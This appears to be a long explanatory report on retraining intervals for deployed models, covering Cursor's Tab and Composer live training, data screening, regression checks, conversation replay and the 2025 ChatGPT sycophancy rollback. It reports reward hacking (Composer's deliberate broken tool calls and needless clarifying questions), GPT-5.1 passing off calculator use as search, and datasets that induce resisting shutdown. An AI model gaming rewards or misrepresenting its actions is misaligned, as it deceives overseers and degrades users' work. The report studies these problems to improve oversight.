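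Recovery from a faulty recommender depends on whether it has changed what people want or only what they click on. If only clicks have changed, rolling back the model and cleaning the log should return behaviour to normal. If people's tastes have changed, the earlier model will serve users who no longer match the data it learned from, and even perfectly corrected new data will record the changed tastes as genuine.

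## What happens when a language model is updated every few hours?

When Cursor updated its coding models every few hours, they became more useful by the company's own measures, but one learned to avoid penalties without doing the work. The evidence is two accounts by Cursor's engineers, one from 2025 about Tab, which completes code as a programmer types, and one from March 2026 about Composer, which carries out whole tasks. Both involve real users, unlike most of the recommender studies, but neither compares short update intervals with long ones.

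### Tab learns when not to suggest

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. It predicts the programmer's next change, and the editor shows the prediction if the model's confidence is high enough. The programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key, and the log records whether they did.

Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub's rival tool, Copilot, used a separate filter for this in 2022. The filter scored each suggestion on 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to change Tab itself. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns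 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance yields an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance yields -0.15. The model therefore maximizes its reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The reward in the live system is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

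Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests in each cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours, so it can update this often without the sampling errors that a small service would face.

The resulting model made 21% fewer code suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, for example, users would have accepted 25 of every 100 old suggestions and rejected 75. The new model would make 79 suggestions in their place, of which users would accept 25 and reject 54.

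When Tab holds back a suggestion, the log has no record of whether the programmer would have accepted it. This is the selective-labels problem, which also affects banks because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Reinforcement learning reduces the problem by making the model's choices partly random, so Tab still shows some doubtful suggestions. But if Tab almost never makes suggestions in a rare programming language, it will get very little evidence that it should start again.

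### One five-hour cycle of Composer

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. Developers usually train such models on simulated tasks. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that training on live use avoids having to simulate that person. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The editor records how people respond to the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words or code) from their sessions.
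2. Cursor's software converts those responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Automated tests check whether the new version has become significantly worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version, and collection starts again.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users over the same period.

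| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error. The results also have more than one possible explanation. A larger share of edits will survive if the model writes better code, but also if it attempts only easy edits. Attempting less may also let the model finish sooner.

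The automated tests include CursorBench, which the company builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) presents this as a way to keep test material out of the training data. But Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, which announced a later model in July 2026, disclosed that an old snapshot of the company's codebase had accidentally entered that model's training data. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though Cursor couldn't tell how large. An operator that draws both its training data and its tests from everyday use has to keep the two separate in every update cycle.

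### Why old data make training harder

Cursor's main technical reason for such short intervals is the need for on-policy data. Tab's training relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem:

gradient of average reward = E[reward × ∇ log π(a | s)].

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action in that state. The gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the average reward fastest. The average E must be over actions of the version being trained, so after an update the formula no longer applies directly to actions logged before it.

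Engineers can correct for this by reweighting the old records, but the correction adds noise. Suppose the old version asked a clarifying question in 1% of sessions and the new one does so in 10%. Each old session with a question must now count ten times, so ten sessions in a log of 1,000 have to represent 100. In long outputs, the weights of individual tokens multiply. If the new version gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old version did, the whole output gets a weight of about 21,000, and that one session can outweigh thousands of others.

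Skipping the correction makes it easier to push a behaviour too far. Suppose users like explanations of about 100 words and the current version writes 200. Shorter explanations get higher rewards in the log, so each update cuts 40 words. If the operator collects fresh data for each update, the length falls to 160, 120 and then 80 words, and users' reactions then favour longer explanations. If the operator keeps training on the first log, the next update cuts the length from 80 words to 40, because that log contains only reactions to explanations that were too long. Jackson and colleagues warn of this kind of over-optimization in their account of Composer. They add that the reward is noisy even with on-policy data, so each update needs a large batch.

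Simulated training also needs fresh data, but the operator can get it without deploying anything. For Composer 2, one group of machines generated practice sessions while another trained the model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor copied new parameters to the first group so quickly that a session could start with one version of the model and end with a newer one. Live training needs a deployment each time, so the need for fresh data shortens the retraining interval only when the data come from real users.

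On-policy data can also be out of date because users formed their habits under earlier versions. Suppose an update makes Composer good at reorganising large codebases. Programmers who gave up on delegating that work a month ago won't all try again this afternoon, so the next five hours of data will barely reflect the improvement. As in the calendar-time illustration above, when the interval is much shorter than the response time, each update is based on only a small part of users' eventual reaction.

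### Two ways to escape a penalty

Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a terminal command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Simple arithmetic can explain the broken calls, though Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and a hard task has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt then gets an average reward of −0.4, while a broken call gets 0. Training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely without ever discouraging broken calls, so the share of broken calls grows. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how anyone noticed the problem.

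The other reward hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour, because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Because of a quirk in the reward, which Jackson and colleagues don't explain, the incentive to ask more never reversed, however rarely the model edited. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate.

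Both faults came from the software around the model, one from a rule about which records to keep and the other from the formula that turned users' reactions into a score. In a live system, reward hacking can exploit any step between the user's reaction and the reward. If a falling edit rate takes a week to stand out on a chart, a model updated every five hours will have been deployed more than 30 times by then. Once the reward is corrected, though, the next update can start to reverse the habit.

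### Do real users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it easier to detect. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there is no outside check on that score. Real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't, so every attempted hack works like a bug report, and a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want.

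That condition is the weak point, because reward hacking happens where the reward and users' wishes differ. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding the examples that could have taught the model this. Monitoring caught the problem with the clarifying questions, while the reward kept pushing the model in the wrong direction. Jackson and colleagues don't credit users' complaints with exposing either hack.

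Operators can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a practice task in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a codebase. The model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both workarounds with automated monitoring tools. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor's engineers also noticed the model writing long chains of reasoning into code comments and sometimes using only the terminal, so they added rewards to discourage such habits.

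One clear advantage of live training is that the model can't benefit from tricks that work only in a simulation. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and learn such tricks. A model trained in the live product can still exploit gaps in how the operator collects and scores the data, as both of Composer's hacks did.

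User feedback does little to catch faults that users like. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model too flattering. A coding assistant might please its users by praising a bad design, or by writing code that works today but contains a security hole. The user keeps the edit and doesn't complain, so both of Composer's quality measures improve. Waiting a day or a week before retraining wouldn't help if nobody finds the hole for a year. When users are unhappy enough to leave, their dissatisfied follow-ups also disappear from the data.

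Real users are therefore most useful for exposing faults that they notice and dislike within a few hours. For other faults, the operator needs measures that don't depend on users' approval, such as security tests or how often the model edits anything.

### Longer tasks stretch the cycle

A five-hour cycle suits Composer only while most tasks are short. As tasks grow longer, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to come every few hours or less often, but to be clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

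To see how this affects the interval, suppose users start tasks at a steady rate and give feedback as soon as each one ends. The table shows how many tasks started in a five-hour collection window would finish within it, and how long the window would have to be for 80% to finish.

| Length of task | Finished within 5 hours | Window needed for 80% to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 5 hours |
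| 4 hours | 20% | 20 hours |
| 8 hours | None | 40 hours |

These figures are generous because Composer's five hours also have to cover training and testing. If Cursor kept the short window, it would train mostly on short tasks and could make the model worse at long ones without noticing. It could deploy new versions while old tasks were still running, but one or two newer versions would go live before an eight-hour task ended, making that task's data off-policy. The remaining option is to lengthen the interval between updates.

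Long tasks also make it harder to tell which step caused a failure. The newer model Grok 4.7 took 110 steps per task on CursorBench 4.1, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, and Cursor trained it mainly on problems that take many hours. A single reward at the end of a task gives little information about any one step. If one of hundreds of tool calls fails, the final reward hardly changes.

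For Composer 2.5, Cursor dealt with this by adding feedback at the point of the mistake. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, the training software inserted a hint listing the available tools and recalculated the model's probabilities for that step. The model was then trained towards those probabilities without seeing the hint. The model learns more from each long run this way, so the operator doesn't have to wait for as many runs. Cursor described the method as part of Composer 2.5's training run, not of live updating. *Scaling up Continual Learning* (Malde, 2026) discusses a similar approach to learning from production and reports that it has problems on long runs with many tool calls, including leakage of the hints.

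Tailoring a model to one customer would lengthen the interval between updates, because a single customer produces training data more slowly. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose coding habits may differ from those of other users. If all users together fill a training batch in five hours, a customer with 1% of the traffic would take 500 hours, or about three weeks, to fill a batch of the same size.

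### What companies disclose about live training

A talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, describes a range of ways to update a model. At one end, a company trains once on a batch of old records. In the middle, it deploys a model, collects a day's records and uses them to improve the next version. At the other end, a system answers a request, learns from the result and uses the updated model for the next request. According to the talk, many businesses still train once on old records, but some have begun to update models while serving users.

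*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a similar starting point, in which models are usually trained offline, on human annotations or simulations, without using what happens after deployment. It proposes extracting reusable lessons from users' sessions and training them into the model's parameters. Cursor's work shows that at least one company was already learning from deployment. Its engineers' 2025 remark that other providers release more slowly came from a competitor and named no company.

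Cognition, which makes the Windsurf code editor, also says that feedback from production directly drives its training runs. In its example, the company realised that its agent had no efficient way to look up definitions in code. Engineers built the tools, added them to both the editor and the training environment, and retrained the model. Users' experience shaped the next version here too, but engineers decided what to change, so their pace limited how quickly feedback could lead to a new version.

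It is unclear whether Composer's five-hour cycle is still running. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). The Grok 4.5 announcement had included a promise to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release more models of its size, but by November the models menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok and not Composer. The announcements of Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 describe training before release but not whether either model keeps learning from live use.

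The interval between named releases is easier to follow. Elon Musk said in June 2026 that SpaceX would release a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, as the Chinese news service 财联社 reported in *马斯克：今年每月都发布一个全新大模型* (2026). Grok 4.5 followed in July and Grok 4.6 in August. In November, the home page still showed Grok 4.7, the third release, when a monthly schedule would have produced about five. Musk said on 10 November that Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning and that the wait was longer partly because of a rewrite of the training software, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

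Named releases can also carry forward the effects of live use. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose parameters anyone can download. Starting again from Kimi would have discarded the parameter changes that live training had made to Composer 1.5, but not the records of users' sessions, which Cursor could have reused. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. Cursor has disclosed that Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor users' work with code and coding agents. This creates a second feedback loop, with an interval of months, alongside any that runs every few hours. If that data includes sessions from when Composer was asking needless questions, Grok 4.5 could have learned the habit even though Cursor had already corrected it in Composer.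 Cursor doesn't say in its announcement whether it removed such sessions.

Keeping those records also creates a security risk. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026, reported that an attacker had copied coding sessions from storage the company shared with Fireworks, a supplier of training and computing services. Cursor had permission to train on these sessions because the users hadn't switched on Privacy Mode. The theft affected fewer than 0.05% of users outside that mode, but some sessions contained passwords or access keys, which the attacker used to reach other company systems. Most of the stolen sessions dated from 2025. A five-hour training loop that uses only on-policy data has little use for sessions that old, so an operator could delete them without slowing it. They are useful mainly for analysis and for training the next named model.

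## How much can people check before the next update?

An operator can check the new data before training, the retrained model before release, and the model's behaviour after release. A shorter retraining interval leaves less time for the first two checks, because both have to finish before release. Monitoring can continue from one version to the next, but each version is live for less time.

The inspection window can be longer than the interval between updates if the operator works on several versions at once. A company could hold each version back for two days of checks and still deploy one every five hours. But each new version would learn from users of a model about ten versions older, which would defeat the purpose of a schedule like Composer's five-hour cycle, which is to supply on-policy data.

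### Reading a sample of the data

Suppose one training example in a thousand contains a fault, such as a high reward for code with a security hole. A reviewer who reads n examples at random has a 0.999ⁿ chance of never seeing one with the fault. That chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 examples. For any rare fault, the number of examples needed to reach 5% is roughly 3 divided by the fault's frequency. The table assumes each example takes two minutes to read.

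| Frequency of the fault | Examples for a 95% chance of seeing it | Reading time | Reviewers for a five-hour cycle | Reviewers for a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours | 2 | 1, part-time |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours | 20 | 2 or 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours | 200 | 25 |

The five-hour column is generous, since it gives reviewers the whole cycle and leaves no time for training.

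A sample of 3,000 examples is enough whether the dataset has a million records or ten billion, but every new batch of data needs its own sample. An operator that deploys weekly needs 100 hours of reading a week. One that deploys every five hours needs those 100 hours about 34 times a week, which is full-time work for 84 reviewers.

If the faster operator had only as many reviewers as the weekly one, they could read about 90 examples per cycle, which gives them a 9% chance of seeing the fault before any one release. If the fault stays in the data, their chance of having seen it will reach 95% by the end of the week. By then the operator may have deployed 33 versions trained on it.

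All of this assumes that reviewers recognise the fault when they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, they have to read twice as many examples. Some faults don't show in any single example, so more reading may not reveal them.

### Data that look harmless

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Training data meant to teach the model business skills also made it more dishonest, a problem discovered only after deployment. Few such cases were known, so the researchers used an automated search to create more. They produced 6,575 small datasets that read like ordinary training data but give a model one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. A model trained on one of these datasets, which contains answers to everyday questions, apologises repeatedly when criticised.

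They then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick the behaviour each would cause from the list of eight. The researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and named a behaviour it did cause 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets cause several behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets cause. If only the target behaviour counts as correct, the model scored 57%, the researchers 21% and guessing 12.5%.

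Three AI auditors all missed the target behaviour in 20% of the datasets in the whole collection. Ye and colleagues designed their search to find datasets that fool AI judges, so ordinary data may be easier to screen. But the auditors knew the behaviour was one of eight, and an operator checking a new batch of data has no such list.

Earlier results were less encouraging. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reported in February that neither leading language models nor human annotators could reliably spot such data before training. In September, *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) found that leading models were still close to chance when simply asked whether a dataset would cause a given failure, such as deception or flattery. The dataset caused the failure in half the test cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 51.0%.

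Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the task. An AI auditor searches the dataset and reports any patterns that might corrupt a model. A second step rates how strongly and how broadly the data push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines those ratings with how common the failure is in general and how prone the model already is to it. The method was right 69.7% of the time on models and datasets that the researchers hadn't used to build it.

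That accuracy would be a problem on a short cycle. If the errors fall equally on harmful and harmless data, an operator that screens 34 harmless batches a week will get about ten false alarms. An operator that screens one a week would get a false alarm about every three weeks and would have time to investigate it.

The same signals can help pick out individual training examples to remove. When Chen and colleagues removed the flagged examples from UltraChat, a public collection of chats, models trained on the rest usually chose fewer bad answers in multiple-choice tests. In longer simulated conversations with one of the models, the improvement was within the margin of error. The tests covered only training on fixed examples, not the reinforcement learning that Composer uses.

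### Screening what users reward

Systems that learn from users' approval need a different kind of data check, because each vote may be reasonable while the pattern across thousands is harmful. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for such patterns automatically. Their method takes pairs of answers that people have compared, reduces the differences to a few dozen features, and has a language model describe each feature, such as "uses emojis". It then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning.

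On LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the strongest examples, one answer correctly refused, and voters overwhelmingly chose the other, which was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in up to 1,000 of these examples and retrained a *reward model*, which predicts the answer people will prefer. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing scores 25%), and it did no worse on other subjects.

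*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such features can predict how training will change a model. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in changes across the whole dataset, and 58% for changes that appeared only with certain kinds of prompt, often about 0.1% of the data. The method correctly predicted that a widely used public dataset would make a model less likely to refuse unsafe requests. It also picked out a tendency to go along with users' speculative physics theories.

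Operators can't use either method to decide what the model ought to learn. LMArena's voters penalised refusals, but the annotators of another dataset, HH-RLHF, penalised answers that complied with violent or illegal requests. An operator that mixes the two datasets has to choose which group to follow.

A feature's description can also mislead. In one dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those questions, though the description alone might suggest that the annotators didn't care about the environment. They recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point for reading the examples.

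Reading 20 examples for each of 32 features would still save time. It would take about 21 hours, so four or five people could do it in a five-hour cycle. But a list of only 32 features covers common patterns, and would probably miss a fault present in one example per thousand.

Using several AI evaluators doesn't remove the need for human review either. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) uses them to help select training examples, and warns that any biases they share may be amplified. It recommends that people audit some of the selected examples, and says that passing the filter doesn't establish that a response is safe or correct.

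### Small losses that add up

Checks on the retrained model usually compare it with the version it will replace. Suppose each update lowers the model's score on a test of factual accuracy by 0.3 points, and an alarm sounds if a new version scores more than one point below its predecessor. With an update every five hours, the model would lose about 1.4 points a day and ten points a week without setting off the alarm. A single weekly update that lowered the score by the same ten points would set it off.

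The remedy is to also compare each new version with a fixed reference version. The total loss passes one point at the fourth update, so the alarm sounds after 20 hours.

Lowering the threshold would be a poor substitute, because test scores vary by chance. Suppose each version answers 10,000 fresh questions and gets about 80% right. Even a one-point threshold would flag about one harmless update in 26, which means two false alarms a year with weekly updates and more than one a week with updates every five hours. Reliably measuring a loss of 0.3 points would take about 140,000 questions, while a loss of 1.2 points needs only about 9,000. Small losses are therefore easier to measure after they have added up, as long as the reference stays fixed.

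The reference model's old score isn't enough to judge a new version against, because conditions change while a model is live. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often several of OpenAI's GPT-5-series models misbehaved in real use. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between that model and the next. This may be partly because OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions and other settings during deployment. A fair comparison requires running the reference model and the new version on the same current prompts.

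### Replaying real conversations

Fixed tests cover only the faults that engineers thought to include. To check more broadly, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last reply from each, and have the new model write a replacement. AI graders count known kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements, and an automated audit looks for new kinds.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared the replay with the company's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a kind of banned content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases and the usual test in 7. The replay's estimates of how often misbehaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

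Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.1 had developed a behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. A replay would have exposed the behavior before release. But for GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers think this was mainly because the replay didn't reproduce the live system closely enough.

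Replay is also less useful when the model has changed only a little. Nine kinds of misbehaviour changed in rate by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and for six of them, assuming no change gave a better estimate than replay did. Consecutive versions on a five-hour cycle would usually differ even less. An operator on that schedule might learn more by replaying conversations with today's version and one from a month ago.

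Detecting rare faults requires very large samples. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 replies to detect any new kind of misbehaviour present in at least 0.003% of them. This is more than the earlier rule gives, because they required ten examples of each kind and allowed for up to ten new kinds. At two minutes a reply, one person would need nearly 12 years of full-time work to read them all. Even with automated graders, OpenAI says the replay method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

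Like the replayed advert logs described earlier, replayed conversations can't reveal a feedback loop, because the users were responding to an older model. The operator has to watch real users after release to see how they react to the new one, and that takes time. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's behaviour between 7 and 21 days after its release. On a five-hour cycle, the operator would have replaced the model 33 times before that period began and about 100 times before it ended. A busy service could collect enough replies in hours, but its operator would never see how people's use of one version develops over weeks.

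### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI was updating ChatGPT far less often than every five hours when it released the overly flattering version mentioned in the previous section. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the model, GPT-4o, in just under a year, which is about one every ten weeks.

The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In its early assessment, the company said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

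Before release, OpenAI ran tests on fixed sets of prompts, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers, and an A/B test with a small number of users. Results on the fixed prompts were generally good, and the A/B test users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", and none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) says he thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

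The A/B test was weak evidence because it measured users' approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win. The expert testers judged by a different standard. The kind of screening Movva and colleagues used might have given an earlier warning. In one of their datasets, answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism were 12 points more likely to win.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on the 25th. By Sunday, its monitoring and users' complaints had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday the 28th it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

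The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would rely more on hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, the company said it would change how it used feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

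A slower schedule did not ensure a good check. Another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same results, because none of them measured flattery. Extra time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it differently, for example by following users in the A/B test long enough to see whether they tired of the praise.

A faster schedule could have made the episode worse. About 14 five-hour cycles would fit in the three days between the completed release and the start of the rollback. If each cycle had trained on the latest thumbs-up ratings, the reward could have pushed the model further towards flattery each time. If the whole change had arrived in steps that small, users might have taken longer to notice it than they did with the sudden change in April. OpenAI would also have had to work out which of many slightly different versions was the last good one.

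## When is faster retraining the safer choice?

Faster retraining is safer when people notice a fault soon after it appears, the training signal penalises it, and the damage in the meantime is small or reversible. Under those conditions, the fault lasts mainly because users are waiting for the next version. Self-defeating loops, like the one the navigation app caused, can also need short retraining intervals to stay stable, but the argument below doesn't depend on a feedback loop.

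### Learning from many small mistakes

The checks in the previous section are meant to find faults before users meet them. In *Low-Stakes alignment* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a situation in which such checks matter much less. A situation is *low-stakes* if any small group of the model's decisions matters little, and people care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

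In a music app, for example, the model may recommend the wrong songs when a new genre appears. Listeners skip those songs, and the next version learns from the skips. The engineers don't have to foresee the new genre, because the model trains on whatever cases arise. The only harm is the bad recommendations made before the retrained version arrives, and a shorter retraining interval means fewer of them.

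Christiano's goal is for the model's total shortfall, compared with a model that does what people want, to be at most of the order of

ρ × k × √T.

T is the number of decisions, and ρ is the largest loss any one of them can cause. The *latency* k is the number of decisions the model makes after a given one before it can learn from it. Halving the latency halves the limit on total loss. Making a hundred times as many decisions raises that limit only tenfold, so the limit on average loss per decision falls by 90%. Because k counts decisions rather than hours, an operator whose traffic doubles has to retrain twice as often to keep k the same.

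The argument holds only if the training signal measures what people care about. Christiano evaluates a decision by all its later consequences, whereas the music app logs only skips. If the app's picks slowly narrow what people listen to, the log contains no penalty for that. Christiano accepts that nobody can fully calculate a decision's consequences, since some take years to appear.

The model must also be unable to corrupt its own training or take resources from people before retraining can change its behaviour. The training method must learn reliably from mistakes. Mathematicians have proved the √T limit for convex losses, which have no false low points where training can get stuck. Neural networks don't have convex losses. Christiano expects a similar limit to hold for them but can't prove it.

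### Where the days go

For a single fault, the reasoning becomes a sum:

harm = harm per day × (days to detect + days to collect data + days to retrain and deploy).

The table shows this calculation for two hypothetical services. The time to retrain and deploy is half the interval, which is the average wait for the next scheduled deployment.

| Service and schedule | Detect | Collect data | Retrain and deploy | Total days |
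|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter, monthly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 16 |
| Spam filter, daily | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Coding assistant, monthly | 180 | 10 | 15 | 205 |
| Coding assistant, daily | 180 | 10 | 0.5 | 190.5 |

The spam filter misses a new kind of scam, and 10,000 scam emails a day reach people, who start reporting them within hours. Monthly retraining lets 160,000 of these emails through, compared with 15,000 for daily retraining. Nearly all the harm on the monthly schedule comes from waiting for a new version of the filter after the problem is known.

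The coding assistant writes 20 edits a day with a security hole that nobody notices for six months. Moving from monthly to daily retraining cuts the total from 4,100 bad edits to 3,810, a reduction of 290. If the operator instead kept the monthly schedule and paid for audits that found the hole in three months, the total would fall to 2,300, a reduction of 1,800.

### When each deployment makes the fault worse

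The sum treats harm per day as constant, but a feedback loop can make it grow. Suppose a reward hack adds one percentage point to the share of faulty answers at each deployment. The model gives 1,000 answers a day, and the first deployment after someone finds the fault removes it completely. The table gives the number of faulty answers.

| When someone finds the fault | Deploying every 5 hours | Deploying every week |
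|---|---|---|
| After ten days, whatever its size | 2,450 | 210 |
| As soon as it affects 5% of answers | 31 | 1,050 |

If an audit or news report reveals the fault after ten days on either schedule, the operator that retrains every five hours does nearly 12 times as much harm as the one that retrains weekly, because by then it has deployed 48 versions, each worse than the last. If an automatic monitor raises the alarm when the fault reaches a fixed level, the fast operator does far less harm, because the fault reaches 5% within a day on the five-hour schedule but only in the fifth week on the weekly one. Fast retraining is therefore much safer with a monitor that measures the fault directly, as Cursor's engineers did when they tracked how often Composer edited code.

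The example assumes that a weekly update moves the model no further than a five-hour one. A week of data might push it further in one step, which would narrow the gap in both rows.

### Why rollback can be quicker

A rollback needs no new data or training, so the harm lasts only until the operator detects the fault and switches models. For the flattering version of ChatGPT, the switch took about a day. In the example above, an immediate rollback on day ten would cut the weekly operator's faulty answers from 210 to 130. An operator that can roll back quickly has less need to retrain often to repair faults.

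Rollback helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault, so it suits faults that a deployment introduced. Faults caused by outside drift are better handled by retraining. For example, if a spam filter misses a new scam, last month's version misses it too, and the operator has to retrain or write a rule by hand. Frequent deployment also makes a rollback less disruptive, because yesterday's model is only a day behind on outside drift.

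### Faults that users reward

If users like a fault, the training signal doesn't count it as a mistake, and retraining sooner won't remove it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add this problem to Christiano's formula. They work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and their paper outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use inside the company. Their version of the limit is of the order of

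ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ε′ is the share of decisions the model still gets wrong after learning everything the training signal can teach it. The second term doesn't contain k, so faster retraining can't reduce it.

Suppose a model makes 100 million decisions, each costing at most one unit, and ε′ is 1%. Ignoring constant factors, the limit changes with latency as follows.

| Latency in decisions | Slow correction | Errors the signal misses | Total |
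|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 million | 1 million | 11 million |
| 100 | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| 10 | 0.1 million | 1 million | 1.1 million |

The first tenfold cut in latency removes most of the total, and the second removes less than half of what is left. After that, only a better signal helps much. Buhl and colleagues propose getting a better signal through *debate*, in which two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right and are rewarded according to a judge's verdict. They don't think current techniques are good enough to make the safety argument convincing.

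The formula also treats ε′ as fixed, but ε′ can rise with each retraining if the signal rewards the fault, as thumbs-up ratings rewarded flattery.

Christiano points out that low stakes don't rule out serious harm. Even if safeguards forced every large change to happen in thousands of tiny steps, an AI system could still do great damage if people couldn't understand what the steps added up to.

### Harm that nobody can undo

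Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most learning methods with formal guarantees rely on trying every kind of behaviour and assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. But a surgical robot can make mistakes it cannot recover from.

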